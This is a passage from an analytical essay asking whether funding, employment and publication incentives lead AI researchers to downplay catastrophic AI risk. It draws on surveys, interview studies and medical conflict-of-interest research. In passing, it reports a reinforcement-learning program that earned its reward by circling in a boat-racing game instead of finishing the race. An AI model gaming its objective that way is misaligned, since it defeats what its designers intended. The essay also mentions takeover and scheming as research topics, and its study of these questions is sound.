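The 5% and 3% figures from the two surveys measure different things. The 5% is the median probability of extinction that respondents gave when asked for one, and the 3% is the share of people who chose existential risk over every other worry. Commentators have used the first to claim that AI researchers see a serious chance of killing everyone, and the second to claim that they hardly think about it. But the same researcher could fit both results. Someone who puts extinction at 5% and is certain that AI is already spreading false news stories could reasonably answer the UCL question with misinformation.

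It is still odd that this researcher worries more about misinformation. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which is far worse than anything misinformation could plausibly do. Perhaps people focus on harms they can see or do something about, rather than multiplying probabilities by deaths, or perhaps they don't fully believe the 5%.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. One version of the AI Impacts question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked only about cases in which humans could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable, but different people answered the two versions, and the extra detail seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also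 cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. The change of wording in the AI Impacts survey still doubled the median among AI researchers, who might be less easily swayed because they are used to working with numbers.

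Together, the two surveys are consistent with researchers rarely denying AI risk outright but usually giving it low priority. If incentives matter, they may therefore affect what researchers pay attention to more than the probability they report when asked.

### The certainty trough

The UCL team expected a researcher's distance from the technology to matter, and cited what the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called the "certainty trough". The people who make a technology know its faults and are fairly uncertain about it. Those one step away, such as managers and committed users, see fewer of its faults and trust it most. Outsiders and people hostile to the technology are also uncertain, so a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle.

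O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain. Their survey gives this only limited support, because it mainly compared researchers with the public, and MacKenzie's certainty trough also predicts differences among researchers. Staff at leading AI companies are closest to the most capable systems and can test models before release. Many academics use those models without seeing how the companies made them, which puts them roughly where MacKenzie placed the most confident people. If this distance made academics too confident that AI is safe, and salaries made company researchers too confident of it, the two errors could cancel out and leave equal medians. But the trough concerns how sure people are, so an academic in it could be just as sure that AI will lead to disaster.

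Interviews from 2025 do not fit the trough well either. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports conversations with 25 researchers that August and September about AI systems that could take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Researchers at the leading companies, the people nearest the technology, were more confident than academics on this question. They mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics were more divided and several expected major obstacles.

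The company researchers also took the dangers more seriously than the academics did, which is the opposite of what the charge against them predicts. Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and those who expressed little concern were largely academics. All the interviewees at leading companies had thought about the idea and described discussing it regularly at work, whereas academics often said they had hardly considered it.

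The interviewees suggested several reasons. Some at the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the leading laboratories. A former company researcher thought that insiders had repeatedly seen sceptical predictions fail. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems will do. One company researcher said that the company's leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them.

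The sample was small and far from random. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and through contacts made in a training programme for safety researchers. David Krueger, who blames habit for the field's lack of concern, co-wrote the paper. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to how common each view is. They are more useful as a warning against assuming that company researchers worry less than academics, since they can be more worried.

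*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger study from late 2025, a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts. Participants in a Delphi study see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. The experts judged that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, both far less severe than extinction. A Delphi study also tends to bring participants' answers closer together, so it is poorly suited to finding disagreement between companies and universities.

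### Safety specialists and older answers

A survey in spring 2023 of specialists in AI safety and governance also found company staff more concerned, on average. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 51 hand-picked experts how strongly they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, such as letting outsiders audit their models. On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff averaged 1.54, people from think tanks and nonprofits 1.36, and academics 1.16.

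The gap between company staff and academics was statistically significant, but the test overstated the strength of the result because it treated one person's answers to dozens of statements as independent of each other. The company staff also worked in safety and governance. They were the employees most likely to support such measures, because they would have little work if their company adopted none of them.

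On individual statements, company staff supported having companies scrutinise one another more strongly than academics did (1.2 against 0.3). They were less supportive than academics of telling a government before releasing a powerful model (0.5 against 1.5), and less supportive than the other respondents of pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9). None of these differences was statistically significant, and with 25 company staff and 13 academics they could easily be due to chance. But they are what we would expect if working for a company does little to change whether people acknowledge a danger but makes them less willing to let anyone stop their employer.

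Answers from before ChatGPT show no gap between academic and industry researchers. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in autumn 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was over the next ten years to make sure that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Academics averaged 2.36 and industry researchers 2.38. Overall, 68% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, again with no detectable difference between the two groups. The survey defined safety research broadly enough to include making systems robust to unusual inputs, which an engineer with no fear of catastrophe would also want.

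Zhang and colleagues also asked how much respondents trusted various organisations to develop advanced AI in the public interest. Industry researchers rated Google 1.25 out of 3 and OpenAI 1.21, lower than academics did (1.40 and 1.55). Only 19 industry researchers rated OpenAI, and some respondents may have been rating a competitor. Still, there is no sign in these answers that working in industry makes people think well of it.

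### Why equal medians are a weak test

The AI Impacts result makes it unlikely that working for a company has a very large effect on researchers' risk estimates. If most company researchers had put the chance of extinction near zero and most academics had put it at 10%, the two groups' medians would almost certainly have differed. A moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

People tend to give round numbers when they estimate a probability like this, so two groups can have the same median even if their opinions differ. Suppose that 35% of academics answer below 5%, 30% answer exactly 5%, and 35% answer above 5%, while the shares for company researchers are 49%, 30% and 21%. Both medians are 5%, although academics are much more likely to answer above 5%. Comparing the share of each group that answered 10% or more would be a better test.

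Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The medians for the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%. Perhaps respondents thought the danger did not depend on the date. But if such a large change in expectations left the medians the same, a moderate effect of salary might too.

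Company researchers were also only 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, which Grace and colleagues found by comparing samples of people who had and had not responded. The true industry median could be well below 5% if those who ignored the email were mostly people who think the subject is silly, or higher if they were worried employees who did not trust a promise of anonymity.

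AI Impacts tried to prevent this kind of bias by describing the survey vaguely, as about the future of AI progress. Only about 10% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, so enthusiasts for the topic did not dominate the sample. But the invitations named AI Impacts and linked to its earlier surveys, which were well known by then. Some sceptics objected to the whole exercise, and one of them, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, refused to take the survey.

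"Industry" is also a crude category. It groups Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the statement on extinction, with Meta, whose chief AI scientist ridiculed the idea. If employees at both companies adopted their employer's view, the pooled median might match the academics' even though their employers had influenced them all. Most company researchers who publish at AI conferences work for neither, and many are at firms with no public position on extinction. Separate figures for each large employer would be far more informative, although readers might easily guess who had said what at a company with few respondents.

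The categories can also overlap. In the 2019 survey, 80% of respondents worked in academia and 35% in industry, so at least 15% did both, as LeCun did for years. Any effect of a company salary on these people would appear in both groups' results and reduce the difference between them.

Finally, academics may have much the same incentives as company researchers. Some have corporate funding, many hope for a company job or have students who do, and all of them gain when their field is admired. They may also have their own reasons to keep quiet about catastrophe. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. If the whole field has a motive to dismiss the risk, comparing academics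 with company researchers will not reveal the effect of that motive.

In the UCL survey, 9% of AI researchers thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, whereas 28% of the British public had said so in a government survey the year before. We would expect this difference if a career in AI makes people think well of it. But the two groups largely agreed about the harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest. They disagreed much more about the benefits. More than a third of the public saw no way in which AI could improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers, who may know of more uses for it. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of self-interest, someone would have to find people who understand the technology as well as AI researchers do but have nothing to gain from it, and there may be few such people.

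## Grants and corporate money in universities

A professor with tenure can say almost anything about AI and keep their job. Universities do not vet papers before publication, and many professors own no shares in an AI company. But machine learning research is expensive, and professors have to raise much of the money for students and equipment from governments, companies and foundations. Academics and company researchers may give similar estimates of AI risk because they have the same motive to dismiss it. If academics do have that motive, it probably comes from their need for this funding.

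### How money could influence someone who is free to speak

Public funders usually ask applicants how their research will benefit society. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), for instance, judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts". An applicant gains little by adding that the work might contribute to a catastrophe. Writing these applications could also change what people believe. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the debaters they surveyed moved towards their assigned side after preparing to argue for it for 15 minutes. A professor may spend weeks every year preparing the case that AI will do good.

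Professors may also keep quiet because they will need another grant in a few years. Other researchers in the field usually review the applications, often anonymously, so applicants can't tell whose opinion will matter and may censor themselves to avoid annoying anyone, even if nobody has threatened them.

Companies also give professors money, sometimes as gifts with few written conditions. A company that dislikes what a professor says can decline to give again. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compare large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argue that such money affects research whether or not the company intends it to, because applicants adjust their proposals to suit the company's views.

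Computing power may matter more than cash. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* presents results from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. In 2021 industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than those of academics. On Canada's national research platform, academics' demand for the chips that train such models had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could recently meet only 20% of that demand. Ahmed told the Financial Times, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, that many researchers had abandoned lines of work because they lacked the computers or engineers to compete with industry. A professor who wants to continue such work may need a company's goodwill.

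Companies recruited nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004, so a supervisor who attacks these companies in public might worry about harming their students' job prospects. Industry's pull may have weakened since then. According to a summary by Business Data Solutions (2026) of Stanford University's annual AI Index, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia.

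The computers and jobs that AI companies offer give professors a reason to stay on good terms with them, but that is different from a reason to deny catastrophic risk. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so a professor could agree with it without offending them. Calling for a law to stop their companies from training larger models would be more likely to offend them.

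Funders can also influence a field by choosing which topics to fund, without changing anyone's opinion. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how the American tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, leading to nearly 2,600 papers. Lawyers usually decided what to fund. They turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous, and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. They also funded basic cancer research that did not mention tobacco. A biologist with one of those grants could have done good, honest work for decades without learning anything about cigarettes. Similarly, a machine learning researcher whose grants all concern image recognition may never have a reason to read the arguments about catastrophe. This would produce the dismissal by default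 that Krueger describes.

### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have studied the funding effect, the tendency of studies to reach conclusions that suit their funders, much more thoroughly than anyone has in AI. In the mid-1990s, doctors disagreed about the safety of calcium-channel blockers, which they prescribe for high blood pressure and angina. In an early study, *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, Stelfox and colleagues (1998) collected articles about the controversy published from March 1995 to September 1996, classed each as supportive, neutral or critical, and asked the authors about their financial relationships with drug companies. Of the supportive authors, 96% had ties to a manufacturer of the drugs, compared with 60% of the neutral authors and 37% of the critical ones.

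Stelfox and colleagues also asked about ties to other drug companies, including those that made competing treatments. Only 43% of the critics had ties to any drug company, and no more than about 6% had ties solely to companies that did not make the drugs. All of the supportive authors had ties to some drug company. If authors were simply favoring their sponsors, many of the critics should have had ties to competitors, which stood to gain from a safety scare. The authors were therefore divided less by which companies they had ties to than by how involved they were in the industry as a whole. AI researchers could be divided in the same way.

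The survey can't show whether the money or the opinion came first. A manufacturer looking for a speaker or consultant would naturally choose a doctor who already thought well of its drug.

The link was even stronger for passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covered 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors who did not know the authors' identities or the study's hypotheses rated each article's quality. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and 29 of these were by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds of reaching this conclusion were an estimated 88 times higher for affiliated authors. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 16 to 477), but even the low end is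 a very large effect. None of the other characteristics, including quality, was associated with an article's conclusion.

Selection must explain some of the effect here too. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a tobacco industry programme, Project Whitecoat, that looked for European scientists with no previous industry connections who might be persuaded to testify against restrictions on second-hand smoke. If an industry recruits people for their opinions, its funding will be associated with those opinions even if the money never changes anybody's mind. This makes little difference to someone who reads the reviews, since the published literature is biased either way.

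Most research on the funding effect concerns individual studies rather than reviews or opinion pieces. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined results from 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the first finding and low for the second. Cochrane had too few papers on side effects to tell whether sponsorship affected those results.

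By the usual criteria for rigor, the sponsored studies did as well as the others on random assignment of patients and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who is receiving which treatment). Cochrane therefore suspects a bias that the standard checks miss. A company could, for example, compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the difference might also have an innocent explanation, if companies only pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. But that would not explain Cochrane's finding that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

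More recent studies mostly agree. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent company-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those that also had other funding. One apparent exception is *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, which found no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 trials of bacteria and other supplements in infant formula. But 32 of the 40 company-sponsored trials (80%) were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 that declared other funding (64%). The ratio between these rates is about the same as Cochrane's, and 11 trials are too few to distinguish it from chance.

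### What carries over to AI

Most academic work in machine learning differs from a drug trial, which has a sponsor, a product and a result that is good or bad for the product. When a company gives a professor a grant for computer vision research, the resulting paper reports how well a method classifies images, not whether AI might cause human extinction. A funding effect in the paper would be an exaggerated claim about the method. Any influence on the professor's opinion of catastrophic risk would have to be more indirect, through gratitude, caution or habit. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that even within medicine, less is known about funding effects in basic science than in clinical trials, though it finds the existing evidence "not reassuring".

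The passive smoking reviews are a closer parallel than the drug trials. Reviewers had to weigh and interpret mixed evidence, as researchers do when asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Funding was associated with the conclusion far more strongly in the smoking reviews than in Cochrane's trials, perhaps because reviewers have more freedom in interpreting evidence than trialists have in counting heart attacks. The evidence on AI catastrophe leaves even more freedom, because it includes almost no direct observations of such an event.

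The tobacco companies, however, all wanted the same answer, whereas AI companies do not, and some say publicly that the risk is serious. Years of litigation also uncovered internal documents showing what the tobacco industry's funding was for. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they have no such documents from technology companies and cannot prove an intention to influence academics. They add that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, which few would say of tobacco. The evidence from medicine is therefore good reason to expect company money to have some influence on academics' published opinions, but it does not show how large that influence is in AI or whether it always favours dismissing the risk.

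### How much company money there is

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They counted grants and awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 52% had received such money at some point. When they also counted doctoral fellowships and previous jobs, including internships, the share with a financial tie rose to 84%. Of the 33 professors who had published on the ethics or fairness of AI, 32 (97%) had such a tie.

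The percentages leave out the 44% of professors whose websites did not give enough information. The first figure, 52%, would be 29% if none of them had received a company grant and 73% if all of them had. The four universities are among the richest and best connected in the field, and the survey counts an internship 15 years ago as a tie. Later writers have not always mentioned these limits. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite the survey as showing that "the large majority" of computer science academics have received money from large technology companies or worked for them.

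Industry's role in AI research looks much larger when measured by authorship than by funding. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that 38% of papers at ten leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one author from industry, up from 22% in 2000. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) found that about 10% of papers at ten top conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged company funding, while 51% acknowledged money from governments or nonprofits. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and had fallen to 9% by 2022. The funding figures are minimums, since authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder. The figures may also leave out free computing time and access to models.

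The company-funded papers had influence out of proportion to their number. Their median citation count was 86, against 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for those with no declared funding. This may be because companies pick the best researchers, or because their money pays for large experiments that others cite. Topics differed less among the three groups than one might expect from the tobacco example. The ten fields each group cited most accounted for 77% of the citations made by company-funded papers, 75% for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72% for those with no declared funding.

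Industry is most dominant in building large systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. But universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, and industry 11%. The number of industry papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. A professor who wants to study the most capable models therefore depends on companies, but one who works on theory or smaller systems can mostly avoid them.

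None of this research examined what the professors believe about AI risk. No published study has tested whether academics with company funding rate the chance of a catastrophe lower than academics without it. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by asking who funds respondents' work in a survey like the one by AI Impacts and comparing answers within universities. They could also repeat the survey to follow people who gain or lose a company grant. Until then, the claim that funding makes academics dismiss catastrophic risk rests on an analogy with medicine.

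### Undisclosed affiliations

If company money does influence academics, readers need at least to know about it. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. The article listed the authors' university posts but, according to Casper and colleagues, did not mention that five of them also had positions at companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI and data companies such as World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and were expressing personal views, but it did not name the companies.

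The article should have given readers that information instead of a general note. But the omission does not show that the affiliations affected the argument. The other 12 authors, for whom Casper and colleagues report no such positions, signed the same text. The article also recommends testing AI systems and reporting incidents, so it does not dismiss AI risk. It disagrees with its critics mainly about how much evidence should come before strict rules. Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence favours the companies, which control much of it, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries made the same appeal for evidence to delay regulation. This criticism is reasonable, and it would be just as strong if all 17 authors were independent.

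The people who investigate these conflicts also have funders. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed a past internship at Google and support from the Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry. Thompson's group at MIT has received grants from Microsoft and IBM, and from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds a good deal of AI safety research. Quartz notes that Google and OpenAI support the AI Index and that company employees help to write it. All of them still published figures that show how powerful the companies have become. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that when the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit, attacked Google's payments to academics, Google pointed out that the nonprofit received money from Oracle, a competitor. That objection, if fair, applies equally to research that Google pays for.

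### Governments as funders

Far more AI papers acknowledge public and nonprofit money than company money, so academics may have more reason to worry about what governments think than about what companies think. Government opinion seems to have worried the senior researchers who, according to Yampolskiy, feared that the paper on malevolent AI might harm the field's funding. Their reaction is the most direct evidence that concern about grants leads some academics to discourage talk of risk, but it is a single anecdote.

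The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, has made the same argument openly. It warns that alarm about AI could turn the public and politicians against the technology and endanger research funding. It gave its 2015 Luddite Award, a mock prize for opponents of innovation, to people who predicted an AI apocalypse. Researchers could therefore have heard the financial case for playing down the risk from people who follow science budgets for a living, and those who remember earlier collapses in AI funding would find it easy to believe. But the foundation is an advocate for the industry, so its position is not evidence of what academics think.

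Both cases involve a fear of how governments might react, but in 2025 the US government gave researchers actual instructions. WIRED reported that March that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had sent new instructions to the outside organisations working with its AI Safety Institute, including universities and companies. It had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these partners, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" and American economic competitiveness. Researchers who wanted to remain useful to the institute now had a reason to describe the same work differently.

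The instructions did not tell anyone to deny that AI was dangerous. The direct financial pressure was also small, because the partnership was not a grant programme. Under US law, a cooperative research agreement of this kind lets an agency share staff and facilities with its partners but not pay them. Researchers may still have taken the change as a sign of which grant applications would succeed. If so, the words "AI safety" should have become less common in American applications after March 2025, while researchers' anonymous risk estimates stayed the same. A lasting change in those estimates would suggest that the new priorities had also affected what researchers believed.

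### When worry attracts grants

Funding for safety research has grown, which weakens the claim that academics have to dismiss AI risk to get money. In 2023 the NSF, the main American funder of computer science, launched a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It offered $20 million for research on making sure that systems built with machine learning behave safely, including in situations their designers did not expect. The NSF's partner in the programme was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also supports many of the researchers most worried about AI.

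Companies have also funded research on AI risk. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than humans, and invited academics and graduate students to apply. A professor who dismissed the risk from such systems would have had trouble writing a convincing application. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute set up a £15 million fund for alignment research.

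These sums are small compared with the rest of the field's funding. The NSF programme's $20 million is a little over 1% of the $1.5 billion that, according to Brookings, US federal agencies allocated to AI in 2021. Most machine learning academics will still be funded for other work. The programme also rewarded people for working on safety whatever they believed about catastrophe. Its idea of safety was broad enough to include an engineer who wants to keep a delivery robot from hitting pedestrians and has never thought about extinction.

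Even so, a researcher choosing a topic needs only one large enough grant, not most of the field's money. A young academic with no established programme may prefer a new fund with few specialists competing for it to a bigger one with thousands of applicants. The incentive therefore favours worry about AI risk for someone who can easily move into safety research, but still favours indifference for someone who has spent 20 years on another problem and has a laboratory to support.

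The new programmes also make it possible to test whether the obstacle was habit, as Krueger suggests, or a lack of grants. If it was a lack of grants, many of the 2023 applicants should have been people who had never published on safety. The NSF has records of who applied, and the applicants' earlier publications are public.

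## Publication, promotion and attachment to one's own work

Young researchers have to publish, and reviewers have long accepted some kinds of work much more readily than others. This pressure also affects people who own no shares and have no funder to please. It would mostly produce inattention to AI risk rather than denial of it.

### From thesis topic to job

Suppose that in 2015 a doctoral student is choosing between two topics. One is beating the best score on a benchmark, a standard test such as labeling a set of photographs. The data and the score to beat are public, and the student will know within months whether a new method works. The other topic is whether a future system, far more capable than any that exists, would resist being switched off. There is no such system to experiment on, and the student might spend a year working out what would count as a result.

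The supervisor has probably published on the benchmark and has a grant that covers it. Even a supervisor who thinks the other question is important might advise leaving it until after the thesis, which is sensible advice for someone who needs papers. Reviewers can check a table of scores fairly quickly. They would find it harder to judge an argument about a machine nobody has built, and could reasonably ask for experiments.

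Even a modest disadvantage with reviewers can delay publication substantially. The three main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, accept 20% to 30% of submissions, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), an analysis of their accepted papers. Suppose a benchmark paper has a 25% chance of acceptance each time it is submitted, and a paper on catastrophe has a hypothetical 10% chance. A student who resubmits until a paper is accepted will need an average of four attempts for the benchmark paper and ten for the other. With three conferences a year, the benchmark paper will take about 16 months and the other more than three years, which is most of a doctorate.

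Employers then look at the results. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) describes acceptance at NeurIPS and ICML as "a valuable commodity used to evaluate researchers". A hiring committee could admire the student's interest in catastrophe and still prefer a candidate with more papers. Jobs in AI safety were also scarce. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research, and that the total was about 1,100 in 2025.

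A lack of data or an agreed method would discourage a student from any topic, so these obstacles can explain neglect of catastrophic risk but not hostility to it. Researchers could neglect the subject for this reason without believing that AI is safe or wanting it to be.

### What highly cited papers leave out

To find out what the field values, Birhane and colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went sentence by sentence through each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and noted every quality the writers treated as desirable. They also graded how much each paper discussed possible harm. Two people graded 40% of the papers, and their grades mostly agreed.

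Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalization (working well on new data) in 89%, building on past work in 88% and quantitative evidence in 85%. Two-thirds did not mention any need in society that the research might serve. Ninety-eight of the 100 did not mention negative effects, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it. Negative effects included any harm, such as bias or loss of privacy.

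When a paper doesn't discuss harm, that is weak evidence of what its authors believe. Readers don't expect a short paper about a faster algorithm to discuss human extinction, and even an author who was very worried about it would probably have left it out. But researchers write these papers to persuade reviewers, so the omissions do suggest that authors saw nothing to gain from discussing harm.

The papers' dates also help to separate disciplinary from commercial incentives. In 2008 and 2009, 24% of the papers had an author from a company, and ten years later 55% did. Only two papers in the whole sample mentioned harm, so almost none did in either period. Growing company influence therefore can't be the main reason for the silence. However, the sample ends in 2019, and NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement about broader impact the following year.

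### Polite disinterest

Krueger met similar silence in conversation. In 2026, he wrote that when strangers at conferences around 2016 asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would tell him that was cool and name their own topic, perhaps computer vision. If he asked whether they worried that AI might destroy the world, they said that they didn't really and that they mostly thought about their research. He felt that they were treating him like a cult member and that they wanted to change the subject without being rude. A few years earlier, people had been more likely to mock the idea openly.

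These are one man's memories from a decade later, and some of the strangers may have been polite while privately thinking he was wrong. Interviews give a better idea of what such people thought when pressed to consider the question.

In *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, a talk at Stanford University, Vael Gates (2022) described interviews with 97 researchers, most of them academics, who had recently had papers at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates spoke to each for 40 to 60 minutes in February or March 2022. The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting only people interested in them.

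Most of the researchers in Gates's study had not thought about what the world might look like in 50 years. Gates thought this was because people "aren't incentivised to think in this direction", though the distant future is hard to think about regardless of incentives. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Gates then argued to them that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five of the 97 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 30 of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment. If their careers had made researchers hostile to the idea, fewer should have accepted it on first hearing. The count is generous, because Gates argued back when people objected, and anyone who accepted the argument even briefly was counted. But it suggests that many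 researchers were unconcerned because the question had never come up.

Far fewer wanted to work on the problem. Of the 55 people who gave Gates an answer about this, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need more knowledge, a more specific research question or some incentive, much the same obstacles the student faced in 2015. Interest among all the interviewees was probably lower, since Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Gates emailed most of the interviewees about five months later, and 42 of the 82 who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Twelve said it had led them to do something new at work, but none of these were among the 13 who had been potentially interested.

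If career worries caused the inattention, established researchers should have been more willing to accept the arguments. Age made no obvious difference, but researchers who accepted the arguments tended to have a higher h-index, a score that rises with the number of well-cited papers a person has written. They may have felt freer to consider an unusual idea, or they may just have known more about AI.

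Acceptance also varied by subfield. Among computer vision researchers, 57% never called the alignment argument valid, compared with 30% in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Each group had only about 20 people. Reinforcement learning researchers often see programs earn their reward in ways nobody intended. Gates gave the example of a program that learned to circle in a corner of a boat-racing game collecting points instead of finishing the race. Researchers who had seen this happen would have needed less persuading, whatever their incentives.

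### How safety became publishable

In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented the subject in terms that reviewers could accept, as a matter of accidents rather than extinction. Its main example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because it had not been instructed to avoid vases, or cover up a mess so as not to see it. The paper suggested experiments for each problem, so a student could study one with existing programs and report numerical results. A researcher could spend a career on such accidents without forming any opinion about extinction. A leading machine learning conference also held its first workshop on AI safety around this time, and Krueger credits the paper and the workshop with making the subject more legitimate.

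Safety papers nevertheless remained rare at the main conferences until 2024. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019 by their titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did the same for 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including those three. The share that each count classed as safety research was:

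| Year | Three conferences | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | – |

The agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it seems, because both relied on closely related language models and almost the same list of topics, and could share the same errors. A broader definition of safety research gives much slower growth. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, a set of publication statistics, lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024. Annual American output grew by 66% over that period and Chinese output by 365%, whereas the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 to 370.

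Most of the recent growth in safety papers at these conferences came from people outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. We would expect this if many researchers had been willing to work on safety once they could publish it. But the share of papers on safety rose fastest just after the release of ChatGPT, which gave researchers new evidence of what AI could do and a system to experiment on. It also gave companies a commercial reason to want models that follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

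Most of the topics that grew suit a conference paper. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the largest in both counts. Many other papers covered training models to behave as intended or attacking them to find weaknesses. Silva and Oduro, who mainly criticize safety research for ignoring harm to Black people, found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. They placed only 28 of 2,182 safety papers under scheming, control of untrustworthy systems, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. In the count of three conferences, 101 of 2,328 fell under the same headings. By either count, a researcher could publish many safety papers without working on the topics that most directly concern catastrophe.

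These low numbers don't prove that reviewers reject work on catastrophe. Much safety research appears in reports, workshops and blog posts, and researchers may never submit it to a conference. The incentive affects that choice if they expect rejection, even when no reviewer has seen the work, but not if they simply want to publish faster.

### Bengio on "looking the other way"

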